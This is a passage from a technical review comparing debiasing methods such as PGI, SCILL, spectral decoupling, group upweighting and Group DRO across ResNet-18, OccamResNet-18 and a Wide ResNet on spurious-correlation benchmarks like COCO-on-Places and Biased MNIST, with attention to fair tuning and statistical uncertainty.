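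Their own method, SCILL, changes the groups and adds weights. It starts with a reference model that relies on misleading features, sorts the training examples by the model's prediction, and checks whether the predictions still differ between the labels. If they do, it splits the examples at the median and repeats the check on each half. Within each final group, the misleading features should be almost useless for predicting the label. SCILL then multiplies each example's loss by $P(y)/P(y \mid g)$, the overall frequency of its label divided by the frequency in its group, so that the labels have the same weighted proportions in every group.

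They tested these groups with four penalties, including PGI and cMMD. On Patched-Colored MNIST, the test set has colours and patches unrelated to the labels. A quarter of the labels are wrong by design, so the best possible score is about 75%. The other test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs written so that shared words no longer reveal whether one sentence follows from the other, with MNLI as the training set. The table gives test accuracy with settings chosen on familiar data, then with settings chosen on data like the test set:

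| Method | Patched-Colored MNIST, familiar | Patched-Colored MNIST, test-like | HANS, familiar | HANS, test-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.64% | 54.53% | 64.88% | 64.88% |
| PGI, majority and minority groups | 51.07% | 64.27% | 65.57% | 66.02% |
| PGI, SCILL | 62.52% | 67.26% | 68.57% | 70.99% |
| cMMD, majority and minority groups | 51.36% | 65.09% | 63.22% | 64.25% |
| cMMD, SCILL | 59.76% | 67.49% | 69.15% | 70.77% |

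SCILL improved predictive group invariance (PGI) in every column, by 3.0 to 11.5 points (computed). With the usual two groups and settings chosen on familiar data, PGI was hardly better than ERM on either dataset. On Patched-Colored MNIST, nearly all of PGI's gain depended on tuning with examples like the test set.

Better group inference alone would not have fixed this. When Chen and colleagues gave IRM the true majority and minority groups on Patched-Colored MNIST, it reached 63.85% with test-like tuning, compared with 70.19% for SCILL groups based on a perfect reference model. The number of groups also matters. SCILL with the IRM penalty scored between 67% and 69% with six to nine groups, but only 58.81% when a stricter check produced 15.

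With settings tuned on test-like data, removing the weights lowered IRM's score from 67.46% to 53.51%, but PGI's only from 67.26% to 66.82%. This fits the argument that PGI does not need balanced labels. But with settings chosen on familiar data, removing the weights lowered PGI's score from 62.52% to 51.00%.

The theory behind SCILL assumes that, within each class, the misleading features are independent of the object. Pasting cut-out boats onto random beaches makes this roughly true in COCO-on-Places. The assumption often fails in ordinary photographs, since a canoe is more likely to be on a river and a container ship in a harbour. The two groups then contain different kinds of boats, and a penalty on unequal average predictions may penalize differences that have nothing to do with the background.

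## What a fair comparison across architectures requires

A difference in score between two methods may come from the methods or from how much tuning, information and computing time each one received. Comparing them across architectures is harder still because a penalty that suits one network may be far too strong for another. *OccamNets* comes closest to a fair test of all three methods. Shrestha and colleagues ran them on ResNet-18 and on OccamResNet-18, a variant that can stop at an early layer and learns to use fewer image regions.

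### What *OccamNets* kept equal

On COCO-on-Places, every method trained on the same 7,200 images for 150 epochs, in batches of 64, with the same random crops and horizontal flips. All methods also used the same optimiser, starting learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay. Shrestha and colleagues adapted the first layer of both networks to the small images in the same way, and gave both the same ImageNet pretraining for the Biased Action Recognition experiments. They ran the main experiments five times and report means and standard deviations.

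They also tuned each method separately on each network, and the selected settings show why this is necessary. The best weight for the PGI penalty was 50 on ResNet-18 and 1 on OccamResNet-18. With a weight of 50 on both, a poor score on OccamResNet-18 might only have meant that the penalty was too strong. The best weight for OccamResNet-18 may be even lower than 1, since that was the lowest they tried. A penalty this weak is also close to no penalty, so a small gain on OccamResNet-18 would be weak evidence about whether PGI can help that network.

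OccamResNet-18 has 8 million parameters, compared with 12 million for ResNet-18, because Shrestha and colleagues reduced its width from 64 to 48 channels to compensate for the extra layers in its early exits. A smaller network might do better on shifted backgrounds simply because it has less capacity to memorise, so they also trained a wider version with 12 million parameters. It scored higher than the small one on all three datasets, by less than one point each time. OccamResNet-18's smaller size therefore does not explain its results, at least without any debiasing method. Shrestha and colleagues did not repeat the check with spectral decoupling, upweighting or PGI.

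Methods trained for the same number of epochs can take different amounts of computing time. On a Titan RTX graphics card, an epoch of COCO-on-Places took 10 seconds for ERM on ResNet-18, 17 seconds for PGI on ResNet-18, and 14 seconds for OccamResNet-18. At those rates, 150 epochs would take 25, 42.5 and 35 minutes. On Biased MNIST, the times per epoch were 40, 67 and 60 seconds. Shrestha and colleagues give no times for spectral decoupling or upweighting, but both add little computation to the loss, so they should take about as long as ERM.

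### What it left unequal

The searches for the best settings differed in size. These are the numbers of settings tried and the values selected for COCO-on-Places:

| Method | Settings tried | Selected for ResNet-18 | Selected for OccamResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral decoupling | 5 | $\lambda$ = 0.1 ("maj.") and 0.001 ("min.") | Same |
| Group upweighting | 4 | $\gamma$ = 1 | Same |
| Group DRO | 16 | $\gamma$ = 1, step size 0.001 | $\gamma$ = 0.5, step size 0.0001 |
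| PGI | 6 | Penalty weight 50 | Penalty weight 1 |

A method that tries more settings is more likely to find a good one. If the settings' accuracies were normally distributed, the best of 4 would be 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 6 would be 1.27 above, and the best of 16 would be 1.77 above (computed). The two extra settings tried for PGI are therefore unlikely to have gained it much over upweighting. Group DRO had by far the most settings tried but did no better than ERM on ResNet-18.

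A bigger concern is that Shrestha and colleagues list one learning rate and one weight decay per dataset for all the methods, and describe a search over other values only for Group DRO, after it did badly on the other two datasets. ERM had no settings of its own, so it received no tuning. The shared weight decay may have hurt upweighting too, since its good results on Waterbirds and CelebA came with much stronger weight decay.

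A shared setting, such as batch size, can still favour one method. Ahmed and colleagues' larger batches contain about nine minority images per class. A random batch of 64 contains 1.4 per class on average, and for any given class, 24% of batches contain none (computed). In those batches, PGI has no minority average to compare with the majority average for that class. Spectral decoupling and upweighting do not need both groups in the same batch. So PGI might have done better with larger batches, unless the code drew the two groups evenly.

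The methods also had access to different information. Upweighting, Group DRO and PGI used oracle groups on COCO-on-Places and Biased MNIST, while ERM and OccamResNet-18 used no group labels. The text of *OccamNets* lists spectral decoupling among the methods without access to the groups, but the table of selected settings gives it separate "min." and "maj." penalties on COCO-on-Places. These can't refer to class size, because each of the nine classes has 800 images. If they refer to the minority and majority groups, the method needed a group label for every training image, and a full search would have covered 25 pairs of values instead of five values. The paper does not explain the two penalties, so only the training code could settle the question. Group labels would not have inflated the method's results much in any case, since it did not improve on ERM on recombined backgrounds with ResNet-18.

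OccamResNet-18 had a different advantage, because Shrestha and colleagues tuned two of its internal settings on COCO-on-Places and reused those values for the other datasets. One setting controls how strongly the first exit favours easy images, and the other sets a minimum weight for each image at the later exits. The model's COCO-on-Places scores therefore benefited from more tuning than just the final search over three exit thresholds. The effect may be small, as those thresholds changed accuracy by only one or two points.

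Finally, they selected settings on validation images with "unbiased backgrounds", but did not specify whether these backgrounds are recombined or unseen. Either way, the search favoured settings that do well on unusual backgrounds, even if they do worse on familiar ones. It also gave the methods with settings to tune some indirect information about the shift, which ERM could not use because it had nothing to tune.

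Shrestha and colleagues also tested EfficientNet-B2 and MobileNet-v3, building an OccamNet version of each with the same number of parameters as the original (9 million for EfficientNet-B2 and 5.5 million for MobileNet-v3). But they trained these networks only without debiasing, and report only their accuracy on Biased MNIST and on recombined backgrounds. They also enlarged the COCO-on-Places images to 224×224 pixels for these two architectures, while ResNet-18 used 64×64, so even the ERM comparison mixes the effects of image size and architecture. These experiments therefore can't establish whether spectral decoupling, upweighting or PGI would help EfficientNet-B2 or MobileNet-v3, which penalty weights would suit them, or how much in-distribution accuracy they would lose. The evidence on the three methods comes from ResNet-18 and a modified version of it.

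### The 2021 study of bias mitigation

The missing search over learning rate and weight decay is surprising because the same three researchers ran one in their earlier study. In that study, Shrestha and colleagues compared ERM with seven methods, including spectral decoupling and upweighting but not PGI. They used one architecture per dataset: ResNet-18 for CelebA, a small convolutional network for the original Biased MNIST, and a question-answering network for GQA-OOD, a set of questions about photographs in which some answers are rare.

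Tuning for each method began with 12 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, then moved to the method's own settings. On CelebA, ERM worked best with a learning rate of 0.001 and no weight decay, while upweighting worked best with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1. Using the same setting for both could easily have put either method at a disadvantage. The search budgets were still unequal. On Biased MNIST, the search for spectral decoupling covered up to 36 combinations of penalty strength and target, while upweighting had no further settings to tune because its $\gamma$ stayed at 1.

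The table gives average accuracy over the groups for CelebA, accuracy on an unbiased test set for Biased MNIST, and the mean of the scores on common and rare answers for GQA-OOD:

| Dataset | ERM | Group upweighting | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 80.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% |
| Biased MNIST | 42.0% | 30.1% | 41.3% |
| GQA-OOD | 44.8% | 30.0% | 46.9% |

Both methods clearly outperformed ERM on CelebA, but part of the gain came with lower accuracy on other groups. Upweighting raised accuracy on blond men from 42.8% to 77.8% and lowered it on non-blond women from 95.9% to 87.4%. Spectral decoupling had similar results, at 73.3% and 88.0%. The Biased MNIST scores are averages of three runs, but Shrestha and colleagues trained only once on CelebA and GQA-OOD, so spectral decoupling's 2.1-point gain (computed) on GQA-OOD could be chance.

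The low scores for upweighting are averages over several ways of defining the groups. On Biased MNIST, Shrestha and colleagues labelled one of the seven misleading factors at a time and left the other six hidden. When they labelled the digit's colour, upweighting reduced the accuracy gap between digits of the usual colour and the rest from 35.9 points to 3.8 (computed), but it did so by making the network less accurate on both, and overall accuracy fell to 19.4%. The gap for a hidden factor, the shapes in the other cells of the grid, grew from 30.0 points to 36.3 (computed), because removing one misleading cue left the network free to rely on another.

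Upweighting's accuracy fell from 21.5% with one labelled factor (the distracting shapes) to 12.6% with three, then rose to 44.0% with all seven. The last figure is above ERM's 42.0%, which contradicts the main text's claim that every method with labelled factors stayed below ERM. Accuracy probably rose because training became similar to ERM on the images with fewer misleading cues. With seven factors that each match the digit 70% of the time, about 67% of the images have at least two unusual values (computed). Most of these share a group with few or no other images, so they all receive nearly the same weight. On GQA-OOD, upweighting scored 43.3% with two groups but 24.2% with 133,328.

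The convolutional network made little use of the digit's position in the grid, even though position predicted the label as well as colour did. The accuracy gap for position ranged from 2.2 to 8.7 points across the methods. When Shrestha and colleagues added layers that supply each pixel's coordinates, the gap grew to between 11.1 and 25.6 points on the same dataset. A method's gain on one architecture may therefore not carry over to another that depends on different cues.

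They also tested how much the choice of tuning data matters, using a score that can give more or less weight to common groups:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}\,\mathrm{Acc}_g}{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}}$$

Here $p_g$ is the share of images in group $g$ and $\mathrm{Acc}_g$ is the accuracy on that group. With $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary accuracy, with $\alpha = 0$ all groups count equally, and with $\alpha = -1$ rare groups count most. Suppose a dataset has an 80/20 split, network A scores 90% on the majority and 40% on the minority, and network B scores 80% and 60% (all values computed):

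| $\alpha$ | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 76% |
| 0 | 65% | 70% |
| −1 | 50% | 64% |

A researcher who tunes for ordinary accuracy would choose A, while one who weights the groups equally would choose B. Shrestha and colleagues trained nine versions of each method and selected among them using seven values of $\alpha$, from −1 to 2. On CelebA, upweighting and Group DRO were among the three methods whose accuracy on blond men varied most with $\alpha$. The two methods that varied least did not improve on ERM.

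They recommended that researchers disclose whether they tuned on data like the test set, try tuning on other data, and test for hidden biases as well as labelled ones. They also advised focusing on methods that need no group labels. *OccamNets* complicates the last recommendation, because PGI, which uses group labels, was the only method tested that clearly improved ResNet-18 on recombined backgrounds. But that study labelled every misleading factor and used only one kind of validation data, so it did not test PGI under the conditions that had caused the most trouble a year earlier.

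### A protocol for the three methods

A fair comparison should first account for each method's access to group labels, because this limits which scores are comparable. Recent papers often sort their tables by label access. *SAGE* (2026) separates methods that use group labels in training, only in validation, or not at all. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) lists label use at each stage and selects every method's final model by worst-group accuracy. This selection rule treats the methods equally, but it makes even methods trained without group labels depend on them for model selection.

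For COCO-on-Places, researchers could run upweighting and PGI twice, once with oracle groups and once with inferred groups, and give spectral decoupling a single penalty for all images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) similarly tests methods that need group labels with both true labels and labels inferred from explanations of the network's predictions. It also keeps minority images scarce in the validation data, as they would be in practice. Tests with deliberately wrong labels are useful too. When Alloula and colleagues assigned up to half of the images to the wrong group, Group DRO and balanced sampling got worse once more than 10% of the labels were wrong, but still did better than ERM. Completely random groups usually did worse than ERM, so they are a good control. If PGI helped just as much with random groups, its gain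 would not come from knowing the backgrounds.

Every method, including ERM, should then get the same number of tuning attempts on each architecture, say 16, spread over learning rate, weight decay and the method's own strength. If a method's best value is at the edge of its range, as with PGI's weight of 1, that range should be extended and the other methods should get the same number of extra attempts. With five final runs each, ERM, spectral decoupling, and two versions each of upweighting and PGI would need 126 training runs. On ResNet-18, these would take at most about 90 hours on the same graphics card, even if every run took as long as a PGI run (computed, leaving out the time to infer groups).

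Baseline scores copied from earlier papers may reflect different tuning. The two published ERM scores for the worst group in CelebA discussed earlier differ by more than 32 points (computed). *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) still copies scores wherever it can, which takes less computation than rerunning the baselines. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) reruns the baselines that have no published scores on two of its datasets, with the same search budget as its own method. It would be better to rerun all baselines this way. Equal treatment should not change what a method is, though. The reproducibility study applied Group DRO to an already trained network to make it comparable with the others, although researchers normally use it from the start of training. Requiring batches too small to contain both groups would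 be the same kind of mistake for PGI.

Each architecture also needs its own ERM baseline, so that methods are compared by their gain over ERM on the same network. The set should include at least one network unrelated to ResNet-18, such as a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, tested eight debiasing methods on four families of networks in several sizes, to see whether a small network that learns from a debiased larger one inherits its robustness. Two of the methods were particularly sensitive to network size and random seed. This evidence comes mainly from text and does not cover the three methods compared here, but it is a good reason to try more than one size.

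A fair comparison should report results on all three COCO-on-Places test sets, because a network can do well on one for the wrong reason. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), which concerns training on preferences between pairs of answers, points out that a model can score well on a test with reversed correlations by relying on the shortcut in the opposite direction. The paper therefore also measures accuracy where the shortcut is uninformative and where it works as in training. A test with recombined backgrounds has the same weakness. If a network treated a canyon as evidence against "airplane", it would classify boats in canyons more easily, but it would do worse on the airplanes in canyons in the in-distribution test set.

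The last requirement is an uncertainty for each difference between methods, which the standard deviation of one method's score does not give directly. Suppose two methods each have a standard deviation of 1.0 point over five runs. The standard error of the difference between their means is $\sqrt{(1.0^2 + 1.0^2)/5} = 0.63$, and the 95% confidence interval is about ±1.5 points (computed). Testing whether PGI helps ResNet-18 more than OccamResNet-18 involves two differences and therefore four means, which widens the interval to about ±1.9 points (computed). Using the same random seeds for all the methods and comparing them seed by seed, as *Selective Tie Learning* does, may narrow the interval.

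These intervals cover only the randomness of training, because all five runs share the same 900 test images. If the first network alone classifies 10% of the images correctly and the second alone 8%, their accuracies differ by two points. The choice of images alone gives that difference a standard error of 1.4 points (computed). Researchers can include this uncertainty by resampling the test images along with the runs.

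## Results on recombined backgrounds, network by network

Two studies compared the methods on images with recombined backgrounds, such as a boat in a canyon, using three networks in total. PGI raised accuracy by at least seven percentage points on the two conventional networks, ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet. On OccamResNet-18, no method clearly beat ERM, which reached 43.4%, slightly more than PGI achieved on ResNet-18.

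### How OccamResNet-18 works

ResNet-18 passes an image through four blocks of layers and classifies it from the output of the last block. OccamResNet-18 adds a small classifier, called an exit, after each block. Exit 0 only helps with training, so the prediction for a test image comes from exit 1, 2 or 3. A gate at each exit estimates whether the network can stop there, and if not, the next block processes the image.

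Exit 0 of OccamResNet-18 gives the most weight to images that it already classifies confidently, so it learns whatever is easiest, which on COCO-on-Places is largely the background. In a single run, it scored 67.2% on in-distribution images and about chance (11.2%) on recombined ones. The later exits give less weight to images that the previous gate would have let stop, so a boat at a lighthouse contributes far more to their training than a boat on a beach. Just Train Twice also uses the failures of one classifier to set the weights for another, but in OccamResNet-18 both classifiers belong to the same network and train together.

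The other change affects which parts of the image the network relies on. Each exit produces a class activation map, a grid with one score per class for each region of the image, and averages the boat scores over the grid to get the boat logit. In regions where the correct class scores below its average, an extra loss trains the network to favour no class. If the hull gives stronger evidence for "boat" than the sand does, the sand should end up with little influence. But if the sand gives stronger evidence, the loss could suppress the hull instead. In Shrestha and colleagues' example images, the maps generally cover a smaller area that includes the object, whereas ResNet-18 also responds to irrelevant parts of the scene.

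They tested the components by removing one at a time. The COCO-on-Places scores are for recombined backgrounds:

| Version | Biased MNIST | COCO-on-Places |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 36.8% | 35.6% |
| OccamResNet-18 with a single exit at the end | 35.9% | 35.0% |
| OccamResNet-18 without region suppression | 48.2% | 37.1% |
| OccamResNet-18 with equal loss weights | 66.3% | 40.8% |
| Full OccamResNet-18 | 65.0% | 43.4% |

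The exits and the suppression help mainly when combined. On COCO-on-Places, the version with several exits but no suppression scored only 1.5 points above ResNet-18 (computed), and the single-exit version, which presumably kept the suppression, scored slightly below it. The version with both scored 7.8 points above ResNet-18. Perhaps the suppression works only when the hull already scores higher than the sand in the map, and training several exits helps to produce such a map.

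Equal loss weights lowered the score by 2.6 points on COCO-on-Places but raised it by 1.3 on Biased MNIST. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that unequal weights leave the later exits too little training signal on Biased MNIST because 59.8% of the digits stop at exit 1. They report no spread for these experiments, so differences this small may be partly due to chance.

Stopping early at test time contributes almost nothing to the gain. On the recombined images, exit 1 alone would score 42.4%, exit 2 43.4% and exit 3 41.4%. Letting the gates choose the exit gives 43.4%, the same as exit 2 alone. The first gate chooses badly. Exit 1 stops 36.5% of the images and gets only 31.3% of them right, although it would get 48.8% of the rest right (computed). On in-distribution images, in a single run, it was right on 94.7% of the images it stopped and would have been right on 64.7% of the others (computed).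 The gate has probably learned to treat a canyon background as a sign of an easy airplane image, so it also stops images of boats in canyons.

The design also improved accuracy on recombined backgrounds for two other architectures, again without any debiasing method. Accuracy rose from 34.2% to 39.2% for EfficientNet-B2 and from 34.9% to 40.1% for MobileNet-v3.

### The methods on COCO-on-Places

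The table gives the means and standard deviations that Shrestha and colleagues report for both versions of ResNet-18. The last column gives the computed change in accuracy on recombined backgrounds compared with ERM on the same network. For OccamResNet-18, "ERM" means its standard training, which includes the exit weights and the suppression loss but no debiasing method.

| Network | Method | In-distribution | Unseen | Recombined | Change on recombined |
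|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ERM | 84.9 ± 0.5 | 53.2 ± 0.7 | 35.6 ± 1.0 | |
| ResNet-18 | Spectral decoupling | 85.3 ± 0.3 | 52.8 ± 0.9 | 35.4 ± 0.5 | −0.2 |
| ResNet-18 | Group upweighting | 84.9 ± 0.6 | 52.3 ± 0.7 | 35.2 ± 0.4 | −0.4 |
| ResNet-18 | Group DRO | 81.6 ± 0.7 | 49.3 ± 1.3 | 35.3 ± 0.1 | −0.3 |
| ResNet-18 | PGI | 77.5 ± 0.6 | 52.8 ± 0.7 | 42.7 ± 0.6 | +7.1 |
| OccamResNet-18 | ERM | 84.0 ± 1.0 | 55.8 ± 1.2 | 43.4 ± 1.0 | |
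| OccamResNet-18 | Spectral decoupling | 84.8 ± 0.4 | 55.3 ± 0.5 | 39.4 ± 0.6 | −4.0 |
| OccamResNet-18 | Group upweighting | 82.9 ± 0.5 | 56.6 ± 1.0 | 42.9 ± 0.8 | −0.5 |
| OccamResNet-18 | Group DRO | 78.6 ± 0.7 | 50.7 ± 2.0 | 40.7 ± 1.5 | −2.7 |
| OccamResNet-18 | PGI | 82.8 ± 0.6 | 55.3 ± 1.3 | 43.6 ± 0.6 | +0.2 |

On ResNet-18, only PGI made a difference. It gained 7.1 points, or about 64 of the 900 test images. The 95% confidence interval from variation between runs is about ±1.2 points (computed), so chance in training cannot explain the gain. The other three changes are smaller than half a point, with intervals of about ±1 point.

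On OccamResNet-18, the changes for PGI and upweighting are within the noise. Spectral decoupling lost 4.0 points, with an interval of ±1.2, and Group DRO lost 2.7, with an interval of ±1.9 (computed). The choice of test images adds uncertainty. If it contributes a standard error of 1.4 points, as in the earlier example of two networks, the intervals widen to about ±2.9 and ±3.2 (computed), and only the one for spectral decoupling still excludes zero.

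PGI's effect also clearly differs between the two networks. The gap between +7.1 and +0.2 is 6.9 points, with an interval of about ±1.6 from variation between runs (computed). But the tuned penalty on OccamResNet-18 was so weak that 43.6% is roughly what one would expect without PGI. The stronger penalties in the search evidently did no better on the validation images, which is more informative than the 43.6%.

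### Two ways to measure a benefit

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that all the methods benefit from OccamResNet-18, with gains of 0.9 to 7.8 points on COCO-on-Places. This is true, but these gains come from comparing each method on two networks, so they don't show whether the method improves OccamResNet-18. Spectral decoupling, for example, scored 35.4% on ResNet-18 and 39.4% on OccamResNet-18, a gain of 4.0 points. But OccamResNet-18 scored 43.4% without spectral decoupling, so adding it to that network lowered the score by 4.0 points.

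The two comparisons are related by simple arithmetic. Let $\Delta_R$ be a method's change against ERM on ResNet-18, and $\Delta_O$ its change against ERM on OccamResNet-18. ERM itself gained 7.8 points from the new architecture, so a method's gain from the architecture is

$$G = 7.8 + \Delta_O - \Delta_R$$

The gain from the architecture is $7.8 - 4.0 + 0.2 = 4.0$ points for spectral decoupling and $7.8 - 0.5 + 0.4 = 7.7$ for upweighting. PGI has the smallest gain, $7.8 + 0.2 - 7.1 = 0.9$, because it had already raised the score on ResNet-18. A method with no effect on either network would gain the full 7.8 points, so a large gain from the architecture is not evidence that the method helps.

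They also claim that existing debiasing methods further improve OccamNets. On COCO-on-Places, three of the four methods lowered the score on recombined backgrounds, and PGI's increase of 0.2 points could easily be due to chance. The claim is better supported for PGI on the other two datasets.

### Biased MNIST and Biased Action Recognition

The table gives test accuracy, with the change against ERM on the same network in brackets (computed):

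| Method | Biased MNIST, ResNet-18 | Biased MNIST, OccamResNet-18 | BAR, ResNet-18 | BAR, OccamResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 36.8% | 65.0% | 51.3% | 52.6% |
| Spectral decoupling | 37.1% (+0.3) | 55.2% (−9.8) | 51.3% (0.0) | 52.3% (−0.3) |
| Group upweighting | 37.7% (+0.9) | 65.7% (+0.7) | 51.1% (−0.2) | 52.2% (−0.4) |
| Group DRO | 19.2% (−17.6) | 29.8% (−35.2) | 38.7% (−12.6) | 52.9% (+0.3) |
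| PGI | 48.6% (+11.8) | 69.6% (+4.6) | 53.6% (+2.3) | 55.9% (+3.3) |

PGI's gains on Biased MNIST are much larger than the noise. The largest standard deviation for any method on ResNet-18 was 1.6 points. Even if every method varied that much on both networks, the interval for a difference would be about ±2.3 points (computed). The test set has 10,000 images, according to *Implicit Visual Bias Mitigation by Posterior Estimate Sharpening* (2023), which used the same three datasets, so the choice of test images matters less here. Upweighting gained less than one point on each network, which could be chance.

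PGI helped most on digits of an unusual size or colour. On ResNet-18, it raised accuracy on digits of an unusual size from 31.3% to 43.8%. But it also made the network depend more on the distracting letters, and the accuracy gap between usual and unusual letters grew from 11.0 to 20.7 points (computed). The letters had little effect on OccamResNet-18 even without PGI, as it scored 64.7% with the usual letter and 65.1% with any other. PGI raised its accuracy on digits of an unusual size from 61.7% to 66.7%.

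The value of combining OccamResNet-18 with PGI depends on how strong the bias is. When each factor matched the digit in 75% of the training images, all the methods had similar accuracy. When the factors matched in 90%, 95% or 99% of the images, the combination was the most accurate, and its lead was especially large at 99%. It also led by at least 11.5 points when Shrestha and colleagues trained on a tenth of the images. With a hundredth of the images, every method's accuracy was close to chance.

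The gains on BAR are much less certain. The test set has 654 photographs, so PGI's gains amount to about 15 extra correct answers on ResNet-18 and 22 on OccamResNet-18 (computed). Both gains are just outside the run-to-run interval of a little over ±2 points (computed), but that interval does not include the uncertainty from such a small test set.

Accuracy on individual actions also varied widely. On fishing, ERM with ResNet-18 averaged 39.9% with a standard deviation of 16.2 points. PGI raised ResNet-18's accuracy on pole vaulting by 17.8 points but lowered it on climbing and throwing by 8.3 points each. On OccamResNet-18, PGI's largest gain was 10.0 points, on diving (all computed). A method that made a network rely on people's actions instead of settings might be expected to improve accuracy on the same actions in both networks, but it is hard to tell with so much variation. Since the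 inferred groups on BAR only separate easy photographs from difficult ones, PGI may have acted as a general form of regularisation.

### The Wide ResNet

Ahmed and colleagues used a modified Wide ResNet, a residual network with more channels per layer. They added a group of four residual blocks to handle the 64×64 images and reduced the widening factor from 10 to 4 to save memory. Their results on recombined backgrounds in COCO-on-Places, again over five runs, were as follows:

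| Method | Groups | Accuracy | Change against ERM (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 29.2% | |
| Group upweighting | Inferred | 30.4% | +1.2 |
| Group DRO | Inferred | 31.8% | +2.7 |
| PGI | Inferred | 36.3% | +7.1 |
| PGI | Oracle | 42.7% | +13.5 |

Upweighting's gain is within its computed interval of about ±1.8 points, while PGI's gains are far outside their computed intervals of ±1.4 with inferred groups and ±1.5 with oracle groups. The inferred groups were only about 80% accurate, which may have limited upweighting's gain, but better labels alone would probably not have helped much, since upweighting did no better with oracle groups on ResNet-18.

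PGI with oracle groups scored 42.7% on both the Wide ResNet and ResNet-18, but its gain on the Wide ResNet was nearly twice as large because that network started 6.4 points lower. OccamResNet-18 also reached about 43%. The small size of the images may limit how many objects a network can recognise, but it can't fully explain these similar scores, because OccamResNet-18 recognised 55.8% of the objects on unseen backgrounds.

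The size of PGI's gain also depended on which validation images Ahmed and colleagues used to choose its settings. For the scores above, they used a mixture of unseen and recombined backgrounds. They then repeated the selection with other validation images. The table gives the resulting accuracy on recombined backgrounds in the test set:

| Validation images | Upweighting, inferred groups | cMMD, inferred groups | PGI, inferred groups | PGI, oracle groups |
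|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen and recombined | 30.4% | 35.9% | 36.3% | 42.7% |
| Unseen only | 29.3% | 35.9% | 31.9% | 37.3% |
| Unseen and in-distribution | 29.3% | 35.9% | 31.9% | 32.8% |
| In-distribution only | 29.4% | 31.5% | 31.9% | 29.2% |

PGI's gain with inferred groups fell from 7.1 points to 2.7 (computed) when no recombined images were available for tuning. With oracle groups, the gain disappeared when tuning used only in-distribution images, even though the training algorithm still had correct group labels. A penalty that lowers accuracy on in-distribution images also lowers the validation score when the validation set contains only such images, so the search tends to select settings that change little. cMMD, which matches features instead of average predictions, kept its full gain in the two middle rows. Anyone who cannot collect validation images with recombined backgrounds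 might therefore do better with cMMD than with PGI, at least with inferred groups.

Upweighting performed better on some other recombined backgrounds. Ahmed and colleagues also trained the Wide ResNet on COCO-on-Colours, where upweighting raised accuracy on recombined colours from 1.1% to 49.1%, close to PGI's 51.6%. On Coloured MNIST, with a smaller network, upweighting raised accuracy from 38.7% to 84.9%, and PGI reached 98.5%. The inferred groups were at least 97% accurate on both datasets, and a plain colour is a much cruder shortcut than a photograph of a scene.

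Upweighting also depended on suitable validation images. When Ahmed and colleagues tuned it on COCO-on-Colours with unseen and in-distribution images, it reached 10.6% on recombined colours, compared with 38.9% for PGI.

### What repeats across the networks

On COCO-on-Places, PGI clearly improved accuracy on recombined backgrounds with both conventional networks, in experiments by different research groups. Upweighting did not change this accuracy by more than the noise on ResNet-18 (−0.4), OccamResNet-18 (−0.5) or the Wide ResNet (+1.2). This agrees with the argument that larger weights cannot replace the missing images of boats in canyons.

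The effect of Group DRO varied by network. It raised accuracy by 2.7 points on the Wide ResNet, barely changed it on ResNet-18 and lowered it by 2.7 points on OccamResNet-18. The gain on the Wide ResNet disappeared when Ahmed and colleagues applied Group DRO to each class separately, with accuracy on recombined backgrounds at 28.2%, a point below ERM. They did not test spectral decoupling, so the evidence on that method comes only from the two versions of ResNet-18.

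The finding that PGI does not help OccamResNet-18 on COCO-on-Places also comes from one study. The architecture may already correct most of the mistakes that PGI would. The results on Biased MNIST fit this explanation, since PGI's gain there fell from 11.8 points on ResNet-18 to 4.6 on OccamResNet-18. PGI still helped, so the overlap is evidently incomplete when there are six misleading factors.

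### Why spectral decoupling might hurt OccamResNet-18

Spectral decoupling did not measurably harm ResNet-18's accuracy, but it lowered OccamResNet-18's by 4.0 points on COCO-on-Places and 9.8 on Biased MNIST. Shrestha and colleagues do not explain this, so the explanations below are conjectures.

The penalty may interfere with the exits. Exit 0 has to be most confident on easy images, because its confidence determines which images it learns from. On COCO-on-Places, the selected penalty strengths were 0.1 for majority images and 0.001 for minority images, if the labels in the published settings refer to those groups. With nine classes, a network that fits every image would have a calculated confidence of about 73% on the majority images and over 99% on the minority images. If the penalty also applies to exit 0, majority images such as boats on beaches would look harder than minority images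 such as boats at lighthouses, and the exit would no longer specialise in backgrounds.

But this explanation does not fit Biased MNIST. The penalty selected there was 0.001 for all images, which still allows a confidence of over 99%, so the exits should have worked almost normally. Yet the loss was more than twice as large as on COCO-on-Places.

Another possibility is that spectral decoupling makes OccamResNet-18 use features that it would otherwise not use. According to *Gradient Starvation*, the starvation that the penalty removes can be beneficial. If the features a network has already learned are enough for the test images, starvation stops it from learning others that could cause overfitting. In OccamResNet-18, the features of the digit or object might be starving some of the misleading ones, and the penalty would then encourage the network to use those misleading features.

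The Biased MNIST scores give this idea some support. With spectral decoupling, OccamResNet-18's accuracy fell by 2.3 points on digits of the usual size and by 10.6 points on digits of other sizes. The gap between usual and unusual values grew by 7 to 8 points each for digit size, digit colour and background texture (all computed). The network therefore seems to have relied more on these three factors, rather than just becoming worse at recognising digits. But it did not start relying on the letters again, and the scores are not enough to tell whether the penalty caused the change by removing starvation.

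Weight decay is a less likely cause. Shrestha and colleagues kept it alongside the logit penalty, contrary to the theory, but they also did so on ResNet-18, where the penalty did no harm. If weight decay had overwhelmed a weak logit penalty, the result should have been close to ERM's, but it was far lower.

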